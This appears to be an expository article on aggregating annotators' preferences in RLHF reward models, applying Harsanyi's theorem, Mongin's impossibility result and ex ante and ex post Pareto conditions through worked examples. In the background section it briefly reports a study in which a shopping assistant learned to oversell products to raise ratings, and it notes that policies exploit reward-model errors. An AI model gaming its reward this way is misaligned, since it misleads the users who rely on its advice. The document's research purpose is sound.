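# Ex ante and ex post Pareto conditions in reward models trained on annotators with different beliefs and values

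## Background: reward models, expected utility and unanimous preference

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that gives a numerical score to a piece of text such as a chatbot's response. Its developers fit it to the judgments of annotators, people who compare or rate responses, and then train a language model to write responses that score highly. Many annotators supply judgments but each response gets one score, so their views are combined into a single ranking. A modest requirement is that when every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response should score higher. Economists call requirements of this kind Pareto conditions, after Vilfredo Pareto.

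People judge a response partly by what they expect to happen if someone follows it and partly by what they want to happen, and annotators can differ on both. This complicates the demand that a reward model respect unanimous preferences. The model could respect annotators' agreement about responses, before anyone knows the facts (*ex ante*), or their agreement about the outcomes that responses lead to (*ex post*). Two results from welfare economics, John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem and Philippe Mongin's 1995 impossibility result, bear on how far a single ranking can respect both kinds of agreement.

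### From comparisons to a trained model

Reward models are used mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF in three steps. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and choose the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model. The policy is the language model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

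The method suits questions without a correct answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Most people can pick a favourite, though nobody can write down a formula for the better one. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. RLHF is now one of several methods developers apply after a model's initial training on text. They also train the model to imitate example answers and use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Human preferences enter mainly through RLHF and closely related methods, some of which fit the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

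The raw data are thin. Annotators often answer on a graded scale, from "much better" to "much worse", but as Lambert notes, developers commonly reduce the answer to a single bit before training: which response won. To get from such bits to scores they need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ is then

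$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With a score gap of 0, each response has an even chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring response has a 73 per cent chance with a gap of 1 and a 95 per cent chance with a gap of 3. Only gaps matter, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the probabilities. Training fits the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$ over all comparisons, where $y^+$ is the response the annotator chose and $y^-$ is the one they rejected.

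For the last step, the policy $\pi$ maximises the expected score minus a penalty for drifting from the base model $\pi_{\text{base}}$, the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y) \,\Big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the base model, though some papers invert $\beta$, so that a larger value allows more drift. Developers want the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people like, and a policy optimized against it without constraint ends up exploiting its errors.

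If nothing else constrains the policy, the solution is $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. So a score gap of 1 between two responses multiplies the odds of the better-scoring one by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$, and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, conclude that errors in combining annotators' views can look minor in the scores but become large in the finished model.

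### Responses as acts

Nothing in the Bradley–Terry formula mentions the future. Yet the worth of much advice lies in what comes of taking it, and the standard tool for thinking about that is the framework Leonard Savage set out in 1954. It has three basic notions. A *state* is a complete way the relevant facts might turn out. An *outcome* is what results in a given state. An *act* yields an outcome in each state. (The words have other uses in machine learning, where "state" often means the prompt and an "outcome reward model" predicts whether a final answer is correct. Savage's senses apply from here on.)

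A response becomes an act when someone follows it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) define a response's usefulness by its real-world consequences, and they model an annotator's immediate feedback as the utility the annotator expects under their own beliefs. In one experiment, they trained a shopping assistant on ratings from customers, simulated by a language model, who did not yet know whether the product met their needs. Ratings rose through training while the customers' actual utility fell below zero, because the assistant learned to describe products more favourably than the facts allowed. In a study with human users, assistants trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome did better on both satisfaction and actual utility than assistants trained on immediate ratings.

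Economists represent such forecasts and wishes together as subjective expected utility. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) gives the usual definition, in which a person ranks acts by their expected utility for a utility function over outcomes and a personal belief over states. For annotator $i$ and an act $f$,

$$U_i(f) = \sum_{s} p_i(s)\, u_i\big(f(s)\big).$$

The belief $p_i(s)$ is the probability that annotator $i$ gives to state $s$, and $u_i(f(s))$ is how good annotator $i$ considers the resulting outcome. Savage's derivation needs infinitely many states, but Mongin points out in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that Anscombe and Aumann's later version also covers finite sets of states. The sum above requires only the finite case. Multiplying $u_i$ by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, so its zero and unit are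 arbitrary.

Suppose a runner with a sore shin and a race in three weeks asks a chatbot whether to keep training. Response $y$ recommends light training, and response $y'$ recommends rest until after the race. The shin has either a mild strain or a stress fracture. If the runner follows $y$, they will run the race if the injury is a strain but break the bone if it is a fracture. If they follow $y'$, the leg will heal in either case but they will miss the race. Let running the race have utility 1 and breaking the bone have utility 0, and let $m_i$ be the utility annotator $i$ assigns to missing the race. If $p_i$ is the annotator's probability of a strain, then $y$ has expected utility $p_i$ and $y'$ has expected utility $m_i$, so the annotator prefers $y$ exactly when $p_i > m_i$.

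| Annotator | Probability of a strain, $p_i$ | Value of missing the race, $m_i$ | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 | 0.7 | train lightly |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.7 | rest |
| Carla | 0.9 | 0.95 | rest |
| Dev | 0.5 | 0.3 | train lightly |

Anna and Ben want the same things but disagree about the shin. Anna and Carla make the same forecast, but Carla hardly minds missing a race. Ben and Carla give the same label for different reasons. So do Anna and Dev, who are harder to tell apart from the data because both favour light training by the same margin of 0.2. If expected utility is the score in the Bradley–Terry formula, Anna and Dev each pick $y$ about 55 per cent of the time, and we could not distinguish them however many times they repeated this one comparison.

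Some experimental evidence suggests that annotators' beliefs affect their labels. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to help improve a self-driving car by choosing between pairs of clips, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third. The shift may not come from beliefs alone, because footage of crashes might also make people care more about safety, but participants' written comments on the car's skills did become more negative after they watched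 it.

According to *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), a central tenet of Savage's approach is that rational people may reasonably hold different beliefs. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) similarly argues that annotators judging whether one sentence follows from another can reach different but reasonable verdicts on the same pair because they have different background knowledge, and developers often treat these differences as noise.

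### When pooling stops being noise reduction

According to Conitzer and colleagues, RLHF methods assume a ground-truth reward that human preferences reflect up to noise. Under that assumption, pooling annotators' preferences is a statistical problem. For example, if $y$ is the better response and each annotator independently picks it 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 annotators will pick it about 98 per cent of the time, and a larger panel will be even more accurate.

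Now suppose that 60 per cent of people firmly prefer $y$ and 40 per cent firmly prefer $y'$. A random panel of 101 produces the same sort of labels, and its majority again favours $y$ about 98 per cent of the time. But the minority's labels are not mistakes that a vote could correct. A larger panel gives a better estimate of the 60 per cent but doesn't determine how much weight the other 40 per cent should have. A training procedure that returns one score sets that weight, whether or not its designers meant it to. This is why Halpern and colleagues hold that reward modelling is a form of preference aggregation when annotators inherently disagree, and that it belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision.

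*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual annotators' labels in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Setting aside cases where everyone had at most a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing several causes per case. Response length played a part in 38 per cent of the MultiPref sample and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 sample, while outright errors in a response played a part in 14 and 24 per cent.

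Their categories describe features of the text, so they do not measure how much of the disagreement comes from differences in belief and how much from differences in values. Some of it seems to come from belief. About a fifth of the cases involved an underspecified prompt. For example, when a prompt asks the model to pretend to be a database server, one response talks about being a server and the other behaves like one. Annotators who disagree about which response is better may want the same thing for the user but have different beliefs about what the user meant.

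Not every label expresses a preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices between texts and found that 91 per cent of the swaps went unnoticed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the most inconsistent annotators from their data reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency leans in particular directions, so a larger sample would not average it away. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* warns that labels may also degrade as annotators tire over a long session, and cites doctors whose prescribing changes over the day. These findings are a reason to check labels before combining them, but even reliable labels may not reflect a single ground truth, because people with stable preferences can still want different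 things.

### Three versions of the Pareto principle

When annotators disagree, someone has to decide how much weight each view gets, but no such decision seems necessary when they are unanimous. This makes the Pareto principle a natural place to start. The principle has three versions, which differ in strength.

*Pareto indifference* requires that if every annotator is indifferent between two options, the aggregate is indifferent too. *Weak Pareto* requires that if every annotator strictly prefers one option to another, so does the aggregate. *Strong Pareto* requires Pareto indifference and also that if every annotator finds one option at least as good as another, and at least one strictly prefers it, the aggregate strictly prefers it. Strong Pareto therefore implies both of the others.

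Pareto indifference alone rules out very little. An aggregate that ranked everything in exactly the opposite order to Anna would satisfy it, because whenever all the annotators are indifferent, Anna is too. Weak Pareto rules out that aggregate but permits one that copies Anna, because Anna strictly prefers whatever all the annotators strictly prefer. Social choice theorists call a person in Anna's position a dictator. Strong Pareto rules out copying Anna if, for some pair of options, she is indifferent, Ben has a strict preference and no annotator has the opposite preference.

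Weak Pareto does not imply Pareto indifference either. Suppose a reward model uses the length of responses only to break ties. It never overrides a unanimous strict preference, so it satisfies weak Pareto, but it ranks one of two responses with different lengths above the other even when every annotator is indifferent between them. If it instead adds a fixed bonus for every extra word, it can also violate weak Pareto, because a long enough response will outscore a shorter one that every annotator slightly prefers. Bias towards length is a familiar problem in RLHF.

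None of the three versions specifies what the options are. Anna, Ben, Carla and Dev all rank running the race above missing it, and missing it above breaking a bone. Any version that covers strict preference therefore determines the whole ranking of outcomes, but it doesn't constrain the ranking of the two responses, because two annotators prefer training and two prefer rest.

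## Respecting agreement before and after the facts are known

The runner's annotators agree about outcomes and disagree about responses, but two annotators can also want different outcomes and still prefer the same response, because each expects it to bring the outcome they want. A reward model that respects their agreement about the response may then recommend one that it would rank below another response in every state, once the state was known.

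*Ex ante Pareto* applies the Pareto principle to acts as annotators see them before they know the state. Write $f \succ g$ when the aggregate ranks act $f$ above act $g$, and $f \succsim g$ when it ranks $f$ at least as high. The weak version of the condition is:

$$\text{if } U_i(f) > U_i(g) \text{ for every annotator } i, \text{ then } f \succ g.$$

Here $U_i$ is annotator $i$'s expected utility, calculated from their own beliefs and values. The condition depends only on the direction of each inequality, not on how strongly annotators prefer $f$ or why. *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2019) uses the strong version, but the weak one is enough for the conflict described here.

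### What "ex post" can mean

The term "ex post" covers several conditions, and ex ante Pareto conflicts with only one of them.

Suppose every annotator finds the outcome of $f$ better than the outcome of $g$ in every state. A condition we can call *sure improvement* requires the aggregate to rank $f$ above $g$. Ex ante Pareto already implies this. For each annotator,

$$U_i(f) - U_i(g) = \sum_s p_i(s)\Big[u_i\big(f(s)\big) - u_i\big(g(s)\big)\Big],$$

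and if every bracket is positive, so is the sum, whatever probabilities the annotator holds. All annotators therefore prefer $f$ ex ante, and the aggregate must too. (If $f$ is better in some states and equally good in the rest, an annotator's expected utility rises only if they give one of the better states a positive probability.)

*Outcome Pareto* requires that if every annotator ranks outcome $x$ above outcome $y$, the aggregate does too. Ex ante Pareto also implies this. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* that we can treat an outcome as an act that leads to it in every state. Annotator $i$'s expected utility from such an act is $u_i(x)$, because the probabilities sum to 1, so unanimity about outcomes is a special case of unanimity about acts. The argument requires the options to include these constant acts. Few real responses have the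 same result whatever the facts, but annotators can compare descriptions of outcomes and take each description as certain.

The remaining condition is *statewise dominance*:

$$\text{if } f(s) \succsim g(s) \text{ in every state } s, \text{ then } f \succsim g.$$

Statewise dominance uses the aggregate's own ranking of outcomes and no annotator's beliefs or utilities, so it is a condition on the aggregate's coherence, not on agreement among annotators. Any aggregate that maximises expected utility satisfies it, provided that it values outcomes the same way in every state. Many theories that reject expected utility also keep statewise dominance, and Mongin and Pivato report that decision theorists find it normatively compelling. *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber 2015) uses a stronger form, in which an act that is better in one state and no worse in any other must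 rank strictly higher, so the aggregate must give every state some weight.

From here on, *ex post Pareto* means the combination of outcome Pareto and statewise dominance. With the strict form of dominance, this combination also implies sure improvement, because if an act makes everyone better off in every state, the aggregate prefers its outcome in every state and so prefers the act. Usage varies among economists. In their 2019 paper, Mongin and Pivato call only outcome Pareto the ex post Pareto principle, and they call its combination with a rationality requirement on society the ex post social welfare criterion. The distinction matters because ex ante Pareto implies outcome Pareto, so any conflict between ex ante and ex post Pareto must come from statewise dominance.

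### A bypass that both annotators prefer

A town council asks a chatbot what to do about a congested main road. Response A recommends building a bypass, and response B recommends a modest repair. The bypass would either bring growth or leave the town quiet. Annotator 1 wants growth, annotator 2 wants quiet, and each thinks the bypass would probably have the effect they want. Both regard the repair as a decent compromise, worth 0.6 whichever effect the bypass would have.

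| | State: the bypass would bring growth | State: the bypass would leave the town quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1's probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Annotator 2's probability | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Annotator 1's utility from A | 1 | 0 |
| Annotator 2's utility from A | 0 | 1 |
| Each annotator's utility from B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total utility from A | 1 | 1 |
| Total utility from B | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Annotator 1 expects $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$ from A, and annotator 2 expects $0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Both expect 0.6 from B, so both label A as the better response, and ex ante Pareto requires the aggregate to rank A above B. But B has the higher total utility in each state. If the aggregate ranks outcomes by total utility, statewise dominance requires it to rank B at least as high as A, which contradicts the ranking that ex ante Pareto requires.

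Sure improvement does not settle the choice between A and B, because in each state one annotator is better off with A and the other with B. Outcome Pareto does not settle it either, because the annotators disagree about how growth and quiet compare with the repair.

The totals above weight the annotators equally. Suppose instead that annotator 1 gets weight $w$ and annotator 2 gets $1-w$. Growth then scores $w$, quiet scores $1-w$ and the repair scores 0.6, so the repair beats both when $w$ is strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. The range widens if both annotators value the repair more. If it were worth 0.85 to each, both would still prefer A, but the repair would beat growth and quiet for any $w$ strictly between 0.15 and 0.85.

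These weights assume that both annotators' utilities run on the same scale from 0 to 1. Doubling annotator 1's utilities would have the same effect as doubling their weight relative to annotator 2's, so choosing a scale also means choosing weights. The conflict arises for any aggregate that ranks the repair above both growth and quiet, even one that does not add utilities. Such an aggregate cannot satisfy both ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance.

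Outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6, the aggregate's own probability of growth matters. Call it $q$. An aggregate that takes expected values over outcomes gives A the score

$$wq + (1-w)(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\big(w-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)\big(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

With $w = 0.7$, this exceeds 0.6 only if $q$ is above 0.75. If $q$ must lie between the two annotators' own probabilities, 0.1 and 0.9, then A can win only when $w$ is above 0.625 and $q$ is also high, or when $w$ is below 0.375 and $q$ is also low. So the aggregate can follow both labels only if its values and beliefs both lean towards the same annotator. Mongin's impossibility theorem generalises this pattern. *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)* (Baccelli and Pivato, 2020) summarises the theorem as showing that ex ante Pareto is essentially incompatible with differing beliefs unless someone dictates.

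An aggregate need not satisfy statewise dominance. Suppose it scores each act by the average of the annotators' expected utilities. It gives the bypass (A) 0.9 and the repair (B) 0.6, so it ranks the bypass higher, as ex ante Pareto requires. But it gives only 0.5 to growth for certain and 0.5 to quiet for certain, so it also ranks the repair above every outcome the bypass could have.

Mongin and Pivato explore making such an aggregate consistent state by state by letting its ranking of outcomes change with the state. In the growth state, the average weights the annotators by the probabilities they gave to growth, 0.9 and 0.1. Growth then scores 0.9 against the repair's 0.6, and in the quiet state the weights reverse. The drawback is that whoever gave the actual state the higher probability has more say over what counts as a good outcome. Mongin and Pivato mention that one could defend this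 as a reward for foresight, but they also record the contrary intuition that questions of social ethics should not depend on whose beliefs happened to be correct.

Opposed beliefs and values do not always cause a conflict. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, two people consider a gamble in which each gains 20 in the state where the other loses 10. Each gives probability 0.6 to the state in which they gain, and the alternative is worth 0 to both in either state. Both expect 8 from the gamble, for opposite reasons, as in the bypass case. But their payoffs sum to 10 in each state, so an aggregate that weights them equally also prefers the gamble whichever state occurs. A conflict requires a rival option that the aggregate ranks higher in every state. This leaves open whether agreement for opposite reasons deserves respect.

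Annotators who label consistently can lead a reward model to favour either A or B, depending on whether they compare responses or outcomes. If expected utility is the score in the Bradley–Terry formula, each annotator picks A over B about 57 per cent of the time. When the same two annotators compare outcomes that they take as certain, annotator 1 picks growth over the repair about 60 per cent of the time and annotator 2 about 35 per cent, so the pooled data favour the repair by 52 to 48. By symmetry, the repair beats quiet by the same margin. A *response-level reward*, a score given directly to a response, is higher for A when fitted to the first set of labels. An *outcome-level reward*, a score given to outcomes and combined with a separate probability model, favours B when fitted to the second set, whatever the probability model predicts. These figures are calculated from the formula, not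 measured in an experiment.

### Starr's traders and Hammond's social observer

The distinction comes from the economics of markets. In the 1950s, Kenneth Arrow extended the theory of competitive markets to uncertainty by treating the same good in different states as different goods. For example, an umbrella delivered if it rains and an umbrella delivered if it stays dry are separate goods, and people trade contracts for each. Standard theorems imply that this market reaches an efficient allocation. In *Optimal Production and Allocation Under Uncertainty*, Starr (1973) asked whether the allocation is still efficient after people learn which state has occurred.

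Starr calls an allocation an Arrow optimum if no redistribution of contracts could raise one trader's expected utility without lowering another's. An allocation is an ex post Pareto optimum if no redistribution could raise one trader's realised utility in the state that occurs without lowering another's. He regards an Arrow optimum as "a normative dead end" because we care about results, not expectations.

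When traders' beliefs differ enough, a trade can satisfy the ex ante Pareto condition but violate the ex post one. Suppose two people trade grain today against grain delivered in a drought. They trade until both value a unit of grain promised for the drought at the same amount of grain today. That value is the trader's probability of a drought multiplied by the marginal utility of grain in the drought, divided by the marginal utility of grain today. If one trader gives the drought probability 0.8 and the other 0.4, the doubter's ratio of marginal utilities must be twice the believer's. Once the drought comes, the probabilities no longer matter, but the ratios are still unequal. Both would have been better off if the doubter had eaten less before the drought and more during it.

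Starr proves the result without assuming smooth utility functions. He also shows that the goods available within any one period and state are divided efficiently, and that the misallocation is between present and future. If beliefs differ enough about every state, the allocation will turn out inefficient whichever state occurs. But Starr adds that no single redistribution would make everyone better off in every state, since the exchange that would have helped in a drought differs from the one that would have helped in a wet year. If there were such a redistribution, it would also have raised everyone's expected utility, and the traders would not have been at an Arrow optimum. The market therefore satisfies sure improvement.

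Starr credits Jacques Drèze with first distinguishing ex ante from ex post efficiency, at a congress in Rome in 1965. According to *Discrepancies between ex ante and ex post efficiency under identical subjective probabilities*, the two no longer conflict for the simple preferences Starr considered when everyone assigns the same probabilities.

Starr compares allocations trader by trader and needs no social ranking of outcomes. Peter Hammond uses such a ranking in a 1981 article, which he summarises in *Abstracts of Articles and Research Papers*. He supposes that society's probabilities differ from individuals' own, or that its attitude to the risks individuals bear differs from theirs. In either case, a social welfare function that evaluates results will not respect people's own preferences for trade in contingent goods, and markets in those goods cannot bring about the result it ranks best.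 Under a technical condition on preferences over time, the government can achieve that result with transfers that depend on the state of the world, followed by ordinary trade in each period.

In *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (Mongin 2019), Hammond traces the ex post approach to James Mirrlees, his supervisor at Oxford, who ascribed it to Peter Diamond. Diamond had used the ex ante approach in a 1967 paper on the stock market, but a footnote recognised the ex post approach as an interesting alternative, which Hammond came to prefer. Hammond also explains that an ex post evaluation need not discard individuals' beliefs. It can combine their probabilities directly through a separate procedure, instead of using each person's expected utility, where probabilities are already mixed with values. It can also adopt individuals' attitudes to risk if the evaluator judges those attitudes ethically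 appropriate.

### The case for judging by results

People have authority over their values but not over facts. Evidence cannot show that annotator 2 is wrong to want a quiet town, but traffic records from similar towns might show that a bypass rarely leaves a town quiet. Mongin and Pivato present this as the classic objection to ex ante Pareto, which extends individuals' authority over values to judgments of fact, where an observer may have good grounds to disagree.

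In the bypass example, the observer does not need to know which annotator is mistaken. If both annotators assigned the same probability $q$ to growth, they would both prefer A only if $q$ and $1-q$ both exceeded 0.6, which is impossible. So whatever belief they came to share, at least one of them would change their label. The experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which a shopping assistant learned to oversell products, illustrates a related danger.

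A second argument concerns consistency over time. Suppose the council follows the annotators and plans the bypass, but first commissions a study that will reveal its effect. If the study predicts growth, both annotators accept the finding, and the bypass is worth 1 to annotator 1 and 0 to annotator 2. The average is 0.5, so an equally weighted aggregate switches to the repair. It also switches if the study predicts quiet. The council can work out in advance that it will abandon the bypass whatever the study finds, which seems a good reason not to plan it. Hammond defends the ex post standpoint in a similar way in work from 1982 and 1983, described by Mongin and Pivato, that connects an observer's consistency over time with the axioms of expected utility.

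Mongin (2015) writes in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that most writers who consider the clash seem to keep social rationality and give up the Pareto principle. He agrees that the principle should give way but thinks the usual argument is incomplete. Even if expected utility is the right standard for each person, one must still show that it applies to an observer who combines many people's preferences. The planned reversal in the bypass example supplies some of the missing argument, because the problem arises for the council and not for any individual annotator.

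### The case for judging by expectations

If the council rejects the bypass, it chooses an option that every annotator considers worse. None of them can accept its reason without changing their mind about the facts or about how to weigh other people's interests. The traditional defence of ex ante Pareto starts from the principle that "individuals' preferences are to count", a phrase Mongin takes from Paul Samuelson, and people have to form preferences about real decisions before they know how things will turn out.

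Mongin doubts that democratic sovereignty supports a principle about preferences, because sovereignty concerns what people decide, and voters can unanimously elect, for strategic reasons, a candidate whom many of them like less than someone else. Reward models add a further difficulty, because annotators usually rate advice that someone else will follow, whereas Starr's traders bear the results of their own bets and so are arguably entitled to make them. Annotators' agreement may still be good evidence of the advice's value, but it is not the consent of the person who takes the risk.

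The ex ante approach also requires less information. An ex ante aggregate can reflect everyone's preference for A without assigning a probability to growth, whereas an ex post evaluation generally needs a probability for each state. The bypass example with equal weights is an exception, because B wins in both states. But if annotator 1 has a weight of 0.7, the result depends on whether the probability of growth is above 0.75, and the annotators disagree about that. A developer who builds an outcome-level reward has to settle this question or choose a method that settles it.

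The deepest argument for the ex ante side is that there may be no outcomes to judge by. Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse, whose work Mongin and Pivato discuss, argue that what counts as an outcome in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. They construct a case in which an ex post observer keeps switching between two options while refining the description.

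To see how this happens in the bypass example, suppose the repair's value of 0.6 to each annotator is an average over two possibilities, a busier main street and a calmer one. Annotator 1 gives a busier street probability 2/3, and values it at 0.9 and a calmer one at 0. Annotator 2 gives a calmer street probability 2/3, and values it at 0.9 and a busier one at 0. Each still expects 0.6 from the repair, so their labels do not change. But the repair's total is now 0.9 in every state, below the bypass's total of 1. With equal weights, an ex post evaluation that favoured the repair (B) under the coarse description favours the bypass (A) under the finer one, although neither annotator has changed their mind. A still finer description of what growth involves could reverse the verdict again.

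Ex ante Pareto gives the same answer however finely the description is refined, because refining it leaves each annotator's expected utilities unchanged. Mongin and Pivato suggest that if the ex ante principle eventually prevails despite its shortcomings, it will be because no genuine ex post alternative exists. In their later paper, they conclude more mildly that the argument favours the ex ante criterion when the only alternative is purely ex post, but may instead support a compromise where one is available.

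A defender of ex post evaluation can reply that the description should include everything the annotators care about and disagree about. On that view, the coarse version of the example was incomplete because it treated the repair as certain when the annotators assigned it different probabilities. The reply is sound in principle but hard to act on, because the designer of an outcome-level reward has to leave some details out. If annotators hold different beliefs about those details, the choice of what to leave out can decide which response scores higher.

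## Harsanyi's theorem and Mongin's impossibility result

The conflict over the bypass depended on the weights. If an aggregate gives annotator 1 a weight of 0.7 and assigns growth a high enough probability, it can rank the bypass first, as both annotators do, without violating statewise dominance.

A small change to the options brings the conflict back. Suppose response C recommends drawing lots between two road designs, with a 0.7 probability of picking the first. The first design would have the same effect on the town as the original bypass, and the second would have the opposite effect. Annotator 1 expects $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$ from C, and annotator 2 expects the same, so both prefer C to the repair. But with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, C scores 0.58 in the growth state and 0.42 in the quiet state, while the repair scores 0.6 in both.

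For any other pair of positive weights, some pair of options produces the same clash. Mongin's theorem generalises this to many annotators, and Harsanyi's theorem covers the case where all annotators have the same beliefs. Both follow from one fact about *mixtures*, which are random choices among options with stated probabilities.

### Why Pareto leads to a weighted sum

Anyone who maximises expected utility values a mixture at the average of its parts. If an annotator gets act $f$ with probability $\alpha$ and act $g$ otherwise, then

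$$U_i\big(\alpha f + (1-\alpha) g\big) = \alpha\, U_i(f) + (1-\alpha)\, U_i(g).$$

Write $V_0$ for the aggregate's evaluation of acts, and suppose that it is linear in mixtures too. A lemma in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* then says what Pareto indifference amounts to. It holds exactly when there are numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and $b$ such that, for every act $f$,

$$V_0(f) = \sum_i a_i\, U_i(f) + b.$$

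A weighted sum satisfies Pareto indifference, and nothing else does. If every annotator gains as much from moving from $g$ to $f$ as from moving from $g'$ to $f'$, then every annotator is indifferent between a coin flip between $f$ and $g'$ and a coin flip between $g$ and $f'$. The aggregate must be indifferent as well, so $V_0(f) - V_0(g) = V_0(f') - V_0(g')$. The aggregate's gain therefore depends only on the annotators' gains. That dependence is linear, because a coin flip between two pairs averages their gains, and mixing both acts in a pair with the same third act shrinks all the gains in proportion. The aggregate's gain is therefore a weighted sum of the $n$ annotators' gains.

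The possible signs of the weights depend on which Pareto condition is assumed. Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, prefers Pareto indifference for that reason. If everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, a designer may want the aggregate to oppose the sociopath's preference. Strong Pareto holds exactly when the aggregate can be written as a weighted sum with strictly positive weights.

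Weak Pareto gives non-negative weights if all annotators share a strict preference on at least one pair of options. The LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* explains why, under this condition, weak Pareto also implies Pareto indifference. (CEV is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to base an AI's goals on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) Suppose everyone is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, and everyone prefers $h$ to $k$. If we mix a small chance of $h$ into $f$ and the same chance of $k$ into $g$, everyone prefers the first mixture, so the aggregate must too, however small the chance. The aggregate therefore cannot rank $g$ above $f$ and, by the same argument, cannot rank $f$ above $g$.

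A reward model that uses length only to break ties satisfies weak Pareto but not Pareto indifference. It is not a counterexample to the argument, because no single numerical score that is linear in mixtures can represent a tie-breaker.

We can apply the lemma to ordinary reward models because their expected scores are linear in mixtures. Apart from the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, reinforcement learning ranks policies by expected score, and a policy that samples its responses is a mixture of those responses. If a reward model gives equal expected scores to any two policies between which every annotator is indifferent, its score for each response must be a weighted sum of the annotators' expected utilities, plus a constant. We derived this from the lemma, which Mongin stated for panels of experts.

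### Shared beliefs

In Harsanyi's 1955 paper, the options are lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts. Economists call this *risk* and reserve *uncertainty* for cases where people form their own probabilities. Harsanyi assumed that individuals and society rank lotteries by expected utility, and concluded that Pareto indifference makes society's utility a weighted sum of individual utilities. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), the original proof contained a mistake, which prompted later economists to publish various proofs.

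The theorem extends to annotators who form their own beliefs, as long as they all arrive at the same belief $p$. Putting $p$ into the weighted sum and changing the order of addition gives

$$V_0(f) = \sum_s p(s) \Big[ \sum_i a_i\, u_i\big(f(s)\big) \Big] + b.$$

The aggregate now maximizes expected utility with the belief $p$ and the utility function $u_0 = \sum_i a_i u_i$. If the weights are positive, it satisfies ex ante Pareto, because its expected utility is a weighted sum of the annotators' expected utilities. It also satisfies outcome Pareto and statewise dominance, because it applies the same utility function to outcomes in every state. So when beliefs agree, ex ante and ex post Pareto are compatible.

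Anna and Carla, for example, both give the runner a 0.9 probability of having only a strain, but Anna values missing the race at 0.7 and Carla values it at 0.95. If Carla's weight is $c$ and Anna's is $1-c$, missing the race is worth $0.7 + 0.25c$ in the aggregate. Light training is worth 0.9, so it ranks higher in the aggregate when $c$ is below 0.8. The theorem doesn't determine $c$. Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, in which an impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being each member of society.

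If all annotators share the belief $p$, the theorem requires the aggregate to use $p$ too, even if the developer has better information. This is the simplest form of the classic objection to ex ante Pareto.

### Is the weighted sum utilitarian?

Harsanyi believed he had given utilitarianism a new foundation. Amartya Sen and John Weymark disagreed. They accepted the mathematics but denied that the quantities in the sum measure well-being. In the theorem, a person's utility function describes which gambles they would accept, and it need not be proportional to how well their life goes.

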